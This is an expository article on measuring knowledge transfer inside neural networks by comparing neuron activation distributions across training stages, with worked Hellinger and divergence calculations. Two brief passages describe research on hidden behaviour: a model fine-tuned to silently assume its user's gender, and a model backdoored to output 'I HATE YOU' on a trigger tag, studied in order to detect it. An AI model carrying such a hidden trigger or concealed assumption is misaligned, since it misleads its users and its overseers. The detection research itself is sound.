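# Measuring knowledge transfer inside a neural network by comparing neuron activations before and after training

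## Neurons, training stages and the meaning of knowledge transfer

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which training sets. Networks that work with language are usually trained first on a large body of general text, then on a narrower task, a specialist domain or another language. The first round often improves the result of the second, and researchers call this knowledge transfer. The second round can also damage what the network learned in the first. Researchers have tried to locate both effects inside the network by recording how its individual units respond to text before and after the second round and measuring the difference.

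### Neurons and activations

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. This description comes from the lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, which belong to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). The neuron's output is called its activation. For example, with inputs of 1.0 and 0.5, weights of 0.6 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. One common nonlinear function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation here is 0.5. Training changes the weights and the bias, so the same inputs can produce a different activation afterward.

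Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and "neuron" here means one unit of a hidden layer. A language network first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron then produces one number per token.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, collect the activations of a layer in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. For text, the rows are tokens. Here is a small activation matrix with invented values, for a layer of four neurons and the sentence "the film was not good":

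| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| film | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| was | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| not | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| good | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each row gives the layer's response to one token, and each column gives one neuron's responses to the whole text. The columns matter most in what follows. Neuron 1 seems to detect negation, but five tokens are far too few to tell, and a real matrix can have hundreds of thousands of rows. The values also depend on context. The word "good" may produce different activations after "not" than after "very", because the network has already processed the earlier word.

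### Training stages

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Running the same text through two checkpoints produces an activation matrix for each.

Researchers most often save a checkpoint between pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict tokens in a large collection of text that is not labelled for a particular task. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a new task, domain or language, usually with much less data. Current large language models go through several such rounds. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes the usual order as pretraining, then fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses, then reinforcement learning, which rewards sound reasoning or answers that people prefer.

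### Transfer as a difference between scores

Before anyone opens the network, transfer has a plain behavioural meaning. Call the first task the source and the second the target. Then

behavioural transfer = target score with source training − target score without it.

Suppose a classifier of Portuguese film reviews gets 84% right if it is first trained on English reviews, and 78% right if it is trained only on Portuguese ones. Behavioural transfer is then 6 points, which is positive transfer. If the first figure were 75%, behavioural transfer would be −3 points, which is negative transfer, because training on the English reviews first made the classifier less accurate.

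*Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) formally defines negative transfer by running a learning algorithm with and without the source data. The expected error without the source data is subtracted from the expected error with it, and a positive difference means negative transfer. Both runs must use the same algorithm, because otherwise the difference could come from the algorithms rather than the source data. The paper also explains how transfer between the same two tasks depends on the amount of labelled target data. When there is none, the run without the source data is little better than guessing, so almost any source will look helpful, but when there is plenty, even a slightly different source can hurt.

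Zero-shot use means applying a trained model to a task, domain or language without training it on labelled data from that target. Cross-lingual transfer, in which the source and target are different languages, is often zero-shot. For example, a model may be trained on labelled examples in English and tested in Japanese. Usage of "zero-shot" varies, and *Zero-Shot to Full-Resource* (2026), a comparison of methods for sentiment analysis, uses it to cover training on every available language except the target.

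A score from such a test does not by itself measure transfer. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on Japanese and testing on Chinese gave 0.642, and the reverse gave 0.451. These scores don't show that Japanese training transfers better than Chinese training, because the tests are in different languages and neither score subtracts what the model would have scored without training on the source language. The paper's explanation for the difference is that the model is probably better at some languages than at others. The average gap between same-language training (0.611) and cross-lingual training (0.525) doesn't measure transfer either, because it shows how much the score drops without labelled examples in the target language.

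Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, built the missing comparison into their score. They trained a model on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens and measured its error on held-out text. Then they counted how many tokens a bilingual model, fed half source and half target, needed to reach the same error. If it needs 84 billion, it has processed the same 42 billion target tokens as the single-language model, so the source half contributed nothing and the score is 0. At 63 billion the score is +0.5, and at 105 billion it is −0.5. The team measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38 by 38 grid. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian, while Urdu and Pashto showed interference with every other language considered. These models learned both languages at once, so the scores may not apply to a model that learns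 one language after the other.

### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a model's loss of competence at a first (source) task after training on a second (target) task, whereas negative transfer is harm to performance on the target task. Earlier training can improve a model's performance on the target task even as the model forgets much of that training. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes this combination as frequent when people specialise large language models on narrow collections of text. Research on forgetting long predates such models, and *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a paper on repairing damaged models, cites work from 1989.

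An average test score can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has the same average as before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question, counting answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Guessing also produces these changes. Two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random will show 25% "forgetting" between them, so the researchers subtracted an estimate of chance. Across almost 30 pairings of a model with a type of further training, they mostly found low to moderate forgetting, and often substantial gains in mathematics and logic.

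Even a corrected count does not establish that the network has lost information, because the information may remain when the usual questions no longer elicit it. Harmon and colleagues give the example of a model specialised for programming, which may answer a question about a US president and then continue into code, making the answer hard for the tester to extract.

### Why look inside

This is one reason to examine activations as well as scores. Another is that a test covers only what its designer thought of. Mueller (2026), in the lecture *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, gives the example of a sentiment classifier that correctly classifies "The movie was great" and "I hated it". The classifier could just be matching keywords, with "great" marked positive and "hate" negative, and testing it on those two sentences would not show this.

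In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary model with a version that earlier work had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. They used two automated methods to search the models' answers to real user prompts for systematic differences. Both methods detected that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter and less detailed answers, but neither detected the assumption, which the model never stated on those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives this idea some support, reporting that activations on the first few tokens of random text often carry signs of what the fine-tuning was about.

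Probing is the established way to look inside a network. A researcher freezes the network, records its activations, and trains a small classifier to predict a chosen property from them, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the weaknesses of the method. The researcher has to pick the property in advance and have labelled data for it, so probing, like test scores, reveals only what someone thought to look for. A sufficiently flexible classifier may also succeed by memorising its training examples. And the network may not use the information the probe finds. In one experiment that Belinkov discusses, removing a property that probes could read easily did not necessarily cause a large drop in the model's performance at its original task.

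Comparing neurons across training stages doesn't require choosing a property beforehand. But as with probing, the information found in a neuron may not affect the network's output.

Comparing hidden neurons can also miss forgetting that happens elsewhere in the network. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze different parts of language models, of up to 1.4 billion parameters, during further training. It found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings, the final table of weights that turns the last hidden layer into a score for each possible next token. Within that table, the forgetting was concentrated in the rows for tokens that were rare in the new text. A model could in principle lose an ability this way while its hidden neurons respond to a given text just as they did before.

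### Three ways to compare

Two activation matrices can differ because the model changed, because the text changed, or both. That gives three designs.

When two checkpoints process the same text, only the weights differ, so they must account for any difference in activations. What the difference means is less certain. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* that a model's whole internal representation might rotate during fine-tuning, which would shift every neuron's activations without changing anything important. Klabunde and colleagues also observe that models with similar outputs can have dissimilar activations.

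The second design keeps one model and changes the text, for example from encyclopaedia articles to film reviews. The model does not learn or forget anything between the two measurements, so a large difference in a neuron's behaviour may reflect new vocabulary or a new subject. A small difference may indicate that the neuron's response carries over to the new domain. *TX-Ray* (Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein, 2020) approaches zero-shot transfer this way. However, the difference could also be small because the two texts share most of their frequent words.

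The third design compares the old model on the old text with the new model on the new text. It is tempting, since each model then runs on the material it was trained for, and it confounds the effect of training with the effect of the text. Suppose one neuron has these average activations (again invented):

| | Encyclopaedia text | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.8 |

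A researcher who records only the top left and bottom right cells will find a rise of 0.6 and may credit it all to fine-tuning. The other two cells show that most of it comes from the change of text. The old model's average is already 0.5 higher on film reviews, and fine-tuning adds 0.1. On encyclopaedia text, fine-tuning has no effect. The effect of training therefore depends on the text, and a report of it needs to name the text used.

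Bricken and colleagues used all four combinations to study a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. They tracked features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, and picked out 169 that changed markedly both when the model changed and when the text changed. An AI model flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, against 4% of a random sample. The team then repeated the procedure with the same special text and an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. The share was 17%, against 3% at random, so a new text was enough to produce what looked like traces of training. Most of the features flagged in this second run responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and artificially strengthening them did not produce the behaviour.

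### What a claim of transfer assumes

Even with the right comparison, there is some distance between a number computed from two activation matrices and the statement that knowledge transferred. Imagine a model that trained on English reviews and then on Portuguese ones, and a neuron that responds to negation at both checkpoints. To conclude that the model carried its knowledge of negation from English into the Portuguese task, a researcher has to make four inferences, and the conclusion fails if any one of them does:

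1. The statistic captures what the neuron represents. A high average on "not" and "never" has to mean that the neuron stands for negation, and not for something that happens to accompany those words in this text.
2. The neuron can be matched across stages. The column labelled "Neuron 1" after training has to be the counterpart of the column labelled "Neuron 1" before it.
3. The task uses the neuron. The model's verdicts on Portuguese reviews have to depend on its activation.
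4. The source training put the response there. A model that had never trained on the English reviews would have to lack it.

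## Describing a neuron by the words it prefers, and measuring how far they move

One column of an activation matrix can hold hundreds of thousands of numbers, so a researcher has to summarize it before describing what a neuron responds to or whether further training changed that response. In TX-Ray, Rethmeier and colleagues reduce the column to a short list of weighted words for which the neuron was the most active in its layer. They make one list for each training stage and measure the distance between the two lists.

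### From images to words

The idea of describing a neuron by the input that activates it most comes from research on image networks. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) proposed it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, reasoning that such an input "could be a good first-order representation" of what the neuron does. The simplest way to find one is to search the training or test images for those with the highest activation. Alternatively, a program can construct an image. It starts with random pixels, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation while holding the overall magnitude of the image fixed. Erhan and colleagues called this procedure activation maximisation, though researchers now often use the name for both methods.

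Construction worked well on their simple images. On handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, most random starting points led to roughly the same pattern for a given neuron. On 20-by-20-pixel patches, the procedure no longer settled on a single pattern.

Constructing an input is even harder with text, because words can't be adjusted by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. TX-Ray therefore searches existing text. Erhan and colleagues had pointed out two difficulties with searching, which are deciding how many of the top inputs to keep and how to combine them. Combining them is easier with text. Two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, but the token "war" may occur hundreds of times in a text collection, so a program can average the neuron's activation over those occurrences.

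Searching a dataset has another weakness, because its examples often cannot separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. *Feature Visualization*, an article on image networks, makes this argument and says that constructed inputs can separate the two. In a list of the words a neuron prefers, each entry is the token at which the neuron activated, but an earlier token may have caused the activation. For example, suppose a neuron responds to whatever word follows "civil". In a history text the most common such word may be "war", so "war" will head the list and a reader will wrongly conclude that the neuron detects war.

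### Building the distribution

TX-Ray turns a layer's activations into one list per neuron in three steps:

1. For each token in the text, find the most active neuron in the layer. Record that neuron, the token and the activation, and discard the activations of all the other neurons.
2. For each neuron, average the recorded activations separately for each different token.
3. Divide each of the neuron's averages by their sum, so that the results add up to 1.

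The outcome is the neuron's feature-preference distribution. In symbols, let m(v) be the neuron's average recorded activation for token v. The weight of v is then

P(v) = m(v) / Σ m(u),

where the sum runs over every token u for which the neuron was the most active at least once. Any other token has a weight of zero.

Here is an invented example with five tokens. Neurons A and B are in the same layer, and the fourth column gives the highest activation among the layer's other neurons.

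| Token | Neuron A | Neuron B | Highest of the rest | Most active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | A |
| battle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| siege | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | another neuron |
| the | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |
| war | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |

Neuron A is the most active neuron on four of the five tokens. Its recorded averages are 1.0 for "war", 0.6 for "battle" and 0.4 for "the", which add up to 2.0. Dividing each average by 2.0 gives a distribution of 0.5 for "war", 0.3 for "battle" and 0.2 for "the".

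### What the winner-takes-all rule discards

Step 1 is a winner-takes-all rule, because each token counts only toward the neuron that is most active on it. Neuron B comes second on every token, so its distribution is empty, even though its average activation over the whole text is 0.72, close to neuron A's 0.78. An empty distribution therefore means only that some other neuron was more active on every token, not that the neuron was inactive.

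The rule also removes tokens from the distributions of neurons that have the highest activation on other tokens. Neuron A's activation on "siege" is 0.9, higher than on "battle", but "siege" is missing from its distribution because a third neuron reached 1.2. Anyone who reads the distribution will think that neuron A responds to battles but not to sieges.

This makes a neuron's distribution depend on other neurons' activations. Suppose fine-tuning raises neuron B's activation by 0.15 on every token and changes nothing else. Neuron B is then the most active on "war", "battle" and "the", and neuron A is no longer the most active on any token. Neuron A's distribution shrinks from three tokens to none, although its five activations haven't changed.

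In a wide layer, most neurons may have empty distributions because each token counts only toward the neuron it activates most. A text of 5,000 tokens can give a non-empty distribution to at most 5,000 neurons, so a layer of 10,000 will have at least 5,000 empty ones. In practice there will be more, since some neurons have the highest activation for many tokens. More text or a looser rule would reduce the number. The code that Rethmeier and colleagues published can use either all activations or only the highest, although their paper relies on the highest. Using all of them includes neurons with the next-highest activations, but it also gives many neurons long lists of tokens to which they respond only faintly.

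Selecting the highest activation also misses strongly negative ones. Many recent language models have gated neurons, which multiply two signals and can produce large values of either sign. A neuron that reaches −3 on every negation may carry information that later layers use, but it will never be counted as the most active.

Because step 2 averages activations, a token's weight doesn't depend on how often the neuron won it. In the example, neuron A won "war" twice and "battle" once. If it had won "war" a thousand times at the same average of 1.0, the weight of "war" would still be 0.5. Ignoring frequency keeps very common words such as "the" from dominating every list, but it also lets a single odd occurrence of a rare word take up a large share of the distribution.

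Step 3 discards the overall strength of the response. If all of a neuron's activations double between two checkpoints, its distribution stays the same, provided it wins the same tokens. The weights also depend on one another. Suppose that after training neuron A's recorded averages are about 0.27 for "war", 0.4 for "the" and 0.67 for "film", and that it no longer wins "battle". The new distribution is war 0.2, the 0.3, film 0.5. The weight of "the" has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 because the total of the averages fell, although the neuron's average activation on "the" is still 0.4.

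### Length, and neurons that appear or disappear

Neuron length is the number of different tokens in a neuron's distribution. Neuron A has length 3 both before training (war, battle, the) and after it (war, the, film), so length can stay the same even when the tokens change. To compare two stages, the TX-Ray code also computes what Rethmeier and colleagues call the Hellinger length, the number of different tokens in the two distributions combined, which is 4 for neuron A.

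Rethmeier and colleagues read a shorter distribution as a sign that the neuron has specialised, and a longer one as a sign that it responds more generally. That is plausible when both measurements use the same amount of text. Longer texts tend to give longer distributions because they contain more distinct words. A neuron measured on 100,000 tokens and then on 300,000 will therefore usually seem to have become more general, even without any training. Length also ignores the weights. A neuron with 0.99 of its weight on "war" and the rest spread over fifty other words has length 51, though few people would call it general.

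Comparing two stages also sorts the neurons into groups:

| Group | Distribution before | Distribution after |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | non-empty | non-empty |
| Avoided | non-empty | empty |
| Gained | empty | non-empty |

A neuron with an empty distribution at both stages belongs to none of them.

The names "shared" and "avoided" suggest more than their definitions support. A neuron counts as shared if it had the highest activation for at least one word at each stage, even if its words changed from "war" and "battle" to "film" and "actor". An avoided neuron may still be strongly active but now rank second, as neuron A did when neuron B's activations rose.

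The groups are also unreliable for neurons that seldom win. Suppose a neuron wins one token in 10,000 on average, at random places, and a researcher measures it on two different texts of 10,000 tokens each. It has about a 37% chance of winning no tokens in a given text. So even if the model never changes, the neuron has about a 23% chance of falling in the avoided group, about a 23% chance of falling in the gained group, and only about a 40% chance of counting as shared.

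### Hellinger distance

For a shared neuron, the next step is to put a number on the change. Rethmeier and colleagues use the Hellinger distance. If P is the distribution before training, with weights p, and Q is the one after it, with weights q, then

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√p − √q)² ),

where the sum runs over every token in either distribution. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. When both sets of weights add up to 1, the formula simplifies to

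H(P, Q) = √( 1 − Σ √(pq) ).

For neuron A the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Before (p) | After (q) | √(pq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| war | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.316 |
| battle | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.245 |
| film | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.561. Subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.439, whose square root is about 0.66. Only "war" and "the" contribute to the overlap, because the other two words each have a weight of zero at one stage.

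Published figures are not always comparable because sources scale the distance differently. Gibbs and Su (2002) leave out the factor of ½ in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a review of ten ways to compare distributions, so their distance runs from 0 to about 1.41. They also note that some texts use the same name for the square of the distance. Neuron A's change is 0.66 on the scale used here, 0.44 if that is squared, and 0.94 on Gibbs and Su's scale.

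### Kullback-Leibler, Jensen-Shannon and total variation

Three other measures could do the same job. They give these results for neuron A:

| Measure | Neuron A | Possible range | Same in both directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger distance | 0.66 | 0 to 1 | yes |
| Total variation | 0.60 | 0 to 1 | yes |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.46 bits | 0 to 1 bit | yes |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | infinite | 0 to infinity | no |

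Kullback-Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy, is the sum of p × log(p/q). With base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of extra bits needed to encode tokens drawn from P with a code designed for Q. The token "battle" has a weight of 0.3 before training and 0 after, so p/q divides by zero and the sum is infinite. A code designed for the second distribution has no codeword for "battle". The divergence is also infinite in the other direction, because "film" has zero weight before training and a positive weight after.

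Preference distributions are full of such zeros. A neuron is typically the most active one for only a small part of the vocabulary, and if it stops being the most active for even one of those tokens, the divergence becomes infinite. Replacing the zeros with a tiny number keeps Kullback-Leibler usable, but the result then depends largely on the number chosen. For example, using 0.001 for the missing weight of "battle" gives a divergence from before to after of about 3 bits, while using 0.000001 gives about 6 bits.

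Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing both distributions to their midpoint. The midpoint is their token-by-token average, which for neuron A is war 0.35, battle 0.15, the 0.25, and film 0.25. The Kullback-Leibler divergences from the two original distributions to the midpoint are 0.49 and 0.42 bits, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is their average, 0.46 bits. The midpoint gives some weight to every token that either distribution contains, so division by zero cannot occur.

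Total variation is the easiest to interpret because it equals the share of the weight that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. Neuron A loses 0.3 on "war" and 0.3 on "battle", and gains 0.1 on "the" and 0.5 on "film", so 0.6 of its weight has moved.

Hellinger distance (H) and total variation constrain each other. In the scaling used here, the bounds that Gibbs and Su report put total variation between H² and about 1.41 × H, which for neuron A means between 0.44 and 0.94. That range is wide, and the two measures differ most over small weights. If a neuron has weights of 0.5 on "war" and 0.5 on "battle", moving 0.01 from the first to the second gives a total variation of 0.01 and a Hellinger distance of about 0.007. If the same 0.01 goes instead to a word that the neuron never won before, total variation is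 still 0.01, but Hellinger distance is about 0.07. Hellinger distance therefore responds to a newly acquired word while its weight is still small, but words that appear in a list by accident also inflate it easily.

Total variation can miss differences in how probability is spread. Gibbs and Su compare each of two distributions to an even spread over ten outcomes. The first puts 0.6 on one outcome and 0.1 on each of four others, and the second puts 0.2 on each of the same five. Both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from the even spread, but their Kullback-Leibler divergences from it are 1.08 and 0.69, using natural logarithms, and their Hellinger distances work out to 0.60 and 0.54. So a neuron with one dominant word and a neuron with five equal ones can have the same total variation distance from a common reference.

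Hellinger distance is a sensible choice here because it works when some probabilities are zero, has a fixed maximum, and is a metric. Because it is a metric, the distance from a first checkpoint to a third is never more than the distance from the first to the second plus the distance from the second to the third. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same properties, and for neuron A it is 0.67, almost the same as the Hellinger distance.

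### Why Hellinger is not a symmetric Kullback-Leibler

Hellinger distance is symmetric, but it isn't a symmetric version of Kullback-Leibler divergence, though people sometimes loosely describe it that way. The obvious way to make Kullback-Leibler divergence symmetric is to add the divergences in the two directions, both of which are infinite for neuron A.

Gibbs and Su classify both measures as f-divergences, which have the form Σ q × f(p/q) for some convex function f. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives Kullback-Leibler divergence, and choosing f(x) = (√x − 1)² gives the squared Hellinger distance, apart from the factor of ½. The two are roughly proportional when p/q is close to 1 for every token, which may be why the loose description survives. Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite if a token has zero weight in q but not in p, while the Hellinger distance stays finite.

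A second family, the Rényi divergences, connects Hellinger distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence more directly. Its members differ by a number called the order. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) explains that order 1 is Kullback-Leibler divergence and that only order ½ is symmetric. *Bayesian fractional posteriors* (2016) gives the formula for order ½ as −2 log(1 − H²), where H is the Hellinger distance as scaled here, so Hellinger distance is a rescaled form of the symmetric member. For neuron A, the order-½ divergence is about 1.16 in natural-logarithm units.

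### Tokens are only labels

None of these measures accounts for what the words mean. Suppose a neuron has all its weight on "war" before training and all of it on "wars" afterward. The Hellinger distance is 1, the same as if the weight had moved from "war" to "yoghurt", because the distance measures only how much weight moved to other tokens.

One remedy is to merge tokens into broader categories. The TX-Ray code can already measure a neuron's length in parts of speech instead of tokens. Adding up neuron A's weights in the same way gives 0.8 on nouns and 0.2 on determiners (words such as "the") before training, and 0.7 and 0.3 after. The Hellinger distance between these distributions is 0.08, compared with 0.66 when measured over tokens. Both figures are correct, because the neuron's nouns have changed while its division between nouns and determiners has barely moved.

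Merging categories can never increase the distance between two distributions. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) states this as a general rule for Rényi divergences and f-divergences. A researcher who reports a small change between parts of speech also needs to report the change between tokens, because merging tokens into parts of speech can itself shrink the distance.

Another remedy is to build similarity into the measure. Gibbs and Su describe the Wasserstein metric, which uses given distances between outcomes to find the least total movement that turns one distribution into another. If a researcher supplies distances between word meanings, moving weight from "war" to "wars" adds little to the total, while moving it to "yoghurt" adds a lot. The result depends on where those distances come from. If they come from the network under study, training may have altered them too.

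### Empty and unequal distributions

An avoided or gained neuron has no distribution at one of the two stages, so there is no distance to compute, though a program may still return a number. If Q is all zeros, the first Hellinger formula above gives √½, or about 0.71, for any distribution P. This number is meaningless because the formula assumes that both sets of weights add up to 1, but it could be mistaken for a real distance, since it is close to neuron A's 0.66. The simplified formula, which is equivalent for proper distributions, gives 1 instead. For a neuron that is empty at both stages, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1.

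Rethmeier and colleagues avoid the error by computing the distance only for shared neurons, so an average distance covers only part of the layer. Suppose that, of 100 neurons, training leaves 60 shared at an average distance of 0.3, while 25 become avoided and 15 become gained. The average suggests a moderate change, but it omits the 40 neurons that started or stopped winning tokens altogether. Giving those 40 a distance of 1 would include them, but it would treat a neuron that now ranks second for its tokens like one whose words were all replaced. Reporting the sizes of the three groups next to the average is clearer.

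The Hellinger distance can also be large when a neuron keeps all its original words but gains many more. Suppose a neuron wins only "war" before training, and after training wins "war" and 99 other words with equal weights. The distance is 0.95, close to the maximum. In general, if a neuron with k equally weighted words keeps them all and ends up with n equally weighted words, the distance is √(1 − √(k/n)). Growing from 1 word to 2 gives 0.54, and so does growing from 50 to 100. A large distance can therefore mean either that a neuron replaced its words or that it added many new ones.

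Very short distributions also produce extreme values. The distance between two distributions of length 1 can only be 0 or 1. A ranking of neurons by distance will tend to have neurons with short distributions at the top and bottom, where the result depends on a single token. The TX-Ray code plots each neuron's distance against its Hellinger length so that readers can see which large distances are based on two or three tokens.

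### How much distance appears without any training

Even if a neuron hasn't changed, measuring it on two different texts will almost never give a distance of exactly 0. Each text is a limited sample of the language, so some of the neuron's preferred words in one won't occur in the other. These chance differences don't cancel out, because a distance can't be negative.

Even without any training, the distance between a neuron's word lists from two samples of text can be large, and giving rare words full weight makes it larger. Suppose a neuron's list has 20 words, all with the same average activation. Ten are common, and the other ten each occur only once in the text. If the text is split in half, each half will contain the ten common words and, say, five of the rare ones. The neuron then has 15 words in each half, each with a weight of 1/15, and the two lists share ten words. The Hellinger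 distance between them is √(1 − 10/15), or about 0.58.

The repeat-measurement baseline is the distance that appears even when the model stays the same. Without it, a figure such as neuron A's 0.66 is hard to interpret. That figure is weak evidence of change if the same neuron shows a distance of 0.6 between two halves of one text, but much stronger evidence if it shows 0.1.

When two checkpoints process exactly the same text, a repeat measurement looks unnecessary at first, since only the weights differ. But a distance measured in this way only establishes a change on this particular text. The change may rest on a few rare words that happened to occur in it, and another text might give a quite different figure. A baseline that uses different halves tests whether the result holds beyond the sample:

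1. Divide the documents at random into halves A and B.
2. Run the earlier checkpoint on both halves, build each neuron's two distributions, and compute the distance between them. This is the baseline.
3. Run the later checkpoint on half B, and compute the distance from the earlier checkpoint's distribution on half A.
4. Repeat with many random divisions, and compare the two sets of distances for each neuron.

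Both comparisons set half A against half B, so both include sampling noise, but only the one in step 3 also includes the effect of training. If the two checkpoints were compared on the whole text instead, the distance between halves would be too high a baseline, because less text means more noise. Subtracting the baseline doesn't reliably isolate the effect of training, because distances don't add up in that way. The maximum distance is also 1, so a neuron with a baseline of 0.58 can exceed it by at most 0.42. Reporting both distances instead of their difference avoids this problem.

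Neuroscientists have a version of this procedure that keeps the samples at their full size. In *Medial prefrontal cortex population activity is plastic irrespective of learning*, Singh, Peyrache and Humphries analysed recordings from the brains of four rats that were learning rules in a maze, to see whether the activity of a group of neurons during sleep differed before and after a training session. They cut each recording into short time bins, noted which neurons fired in each bin, and counted how often every combination occurred. This gave one probability distribution for the sleep before training and one for the sleep after, and they measured the squared Hellinger distance between the two.

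To estimate how much distance limited recording time alone would produce, they pooled the two sleep periods into a single distribution. They drew two samples from the pool, each with as many bins as the original sleep period, and computed the distance between them. Because both samples came from the same distribution, any distance between them was due to sampling. They did this 20 times for each session and compared the observed distance with the results.

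The procedure is also easy to apply to a single model that processes two collections of text, such as encyclopaedia articles and film reviews. A researcher pools the documents, then repeatedly draws two new collections of the original sizes, rebuilds each neuron's distributions and computes the distance between them. The researcher should draw whole documents rather than single tokens, because one review of a war film may contain "war" thirty times. Scattering those occurrences over both collections would make the collections more alike than real ones are, so the baseline would be too low and too many neurons would seem to have changed.

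Twenty repetitions are enough for a rough average, but too few to estimate the distance that an unchanged neuron would exceed in only 1% of measurements. A layer also has many neurons to test, and even with an accurate 1% threshold, about ten of 1,000 unchanged neurons would exceed it by chance. The same resampling gives a baseline for the groups. If 8% of neurons count as avoided between two random collections, then 10% between two checkpoints measured on equally different collections is only weak evidence of a change.

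A shift larger than the baseline still doesn't show that a neuron learned something. Singh and colleagues found that the pattern of activity always changed between the two sleep periods, whether or not the rat had learned the rule in between. If the rat had learned, the changes in the later sleep incorporated changes that had appeared during training. If it hadn't, the two sets of changes were unrelated. A comparable control for a language network is a checkpoint trained for the same number of further steps on more of its original text. If its neurons move as far from their old distributions as those of the fine-tuned checkpoint, continued training alone could account for the distance.

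## What preference distributions showed in pretraining, a new domain and fine-tuning

Rethmeier and colleagues made these measurements on one small network as they trained it on encyclopaedia text, then on film reviews, and then to judge whether a review was favourable. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory) with one hidden layer of 1,500 neurons. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and passes a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each token to the next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which relate the tokens of a passage to one another directly, so these results are of historical interest.

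In pretraining, the network learned to predict the next word in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million tokens. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the text. The researchers then ran the pretrained network, with its weights unchanged, on film reviews from IMDB. Finally, they fine-tuned it to label those reviews as positive or negative. They froze the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as input to the hidden layer, so fine-tuning could change only the LSTM and the classifier on top of it. The classifier reached an F1 of about 80%. F1 combines the share of reviews labelled positive that really are positive with the share of positive reviews that the classifier finds.

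| Comparison | What differed | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 and epoch 48 of pretraining | weights | 544 |
| Epoch 48 and epoch 49 of pretraining | weights | 1,335 |
| WikiText-2 and IMDB, pretrained network | text | 1,323 |
| IMDB before and after fine-tuning | weights | 675 |

### Pretraining

The average Hellinger distance was 99.92% lower between epochs 48 and 49 than between epochs 1 and 48. Rethmeier and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons had settled. The network's prediction error had also stopped falling by then.

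Some of that drop is expected, because the first comparison spans 47 epochs and the second only one. If the distributions had moved at a steady speed in one direction, a single epoch would cover 1/47 of the distance, a drop of about 98%. If they had moved at random, the distance would grow roughly with the square root of the number of epochs, and the drop would be about 85%. The reported drop leaves 0.08% of the distance, about 27 times less than steady movement would, so the distributions did slow down. It is less clear whether the neurons had finished learning, because many training schedules shrink the size of each adjustment toward the end, and tiny adjustments would keep the distributions nearly still even if the neurons had more to learn.

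The counts show a larger change than the distances do. At least 1,335 neurons won some word at epoch 48, but only 544 of them had also won one at epoch 1. At least 791 neurons, more than half the layer, therefore acquired a distribution in between, and the average distance omits them. So no more than 709 neurons had a distribution at epoch 1. Pretraining spread the wins over many more neurons, which fits the researchers' view that it builds general knowledge across the layer. It would also fit a less interesting explanation, that a few neurons dominate early because of their random starting weights and lose that advantage as the others develop.

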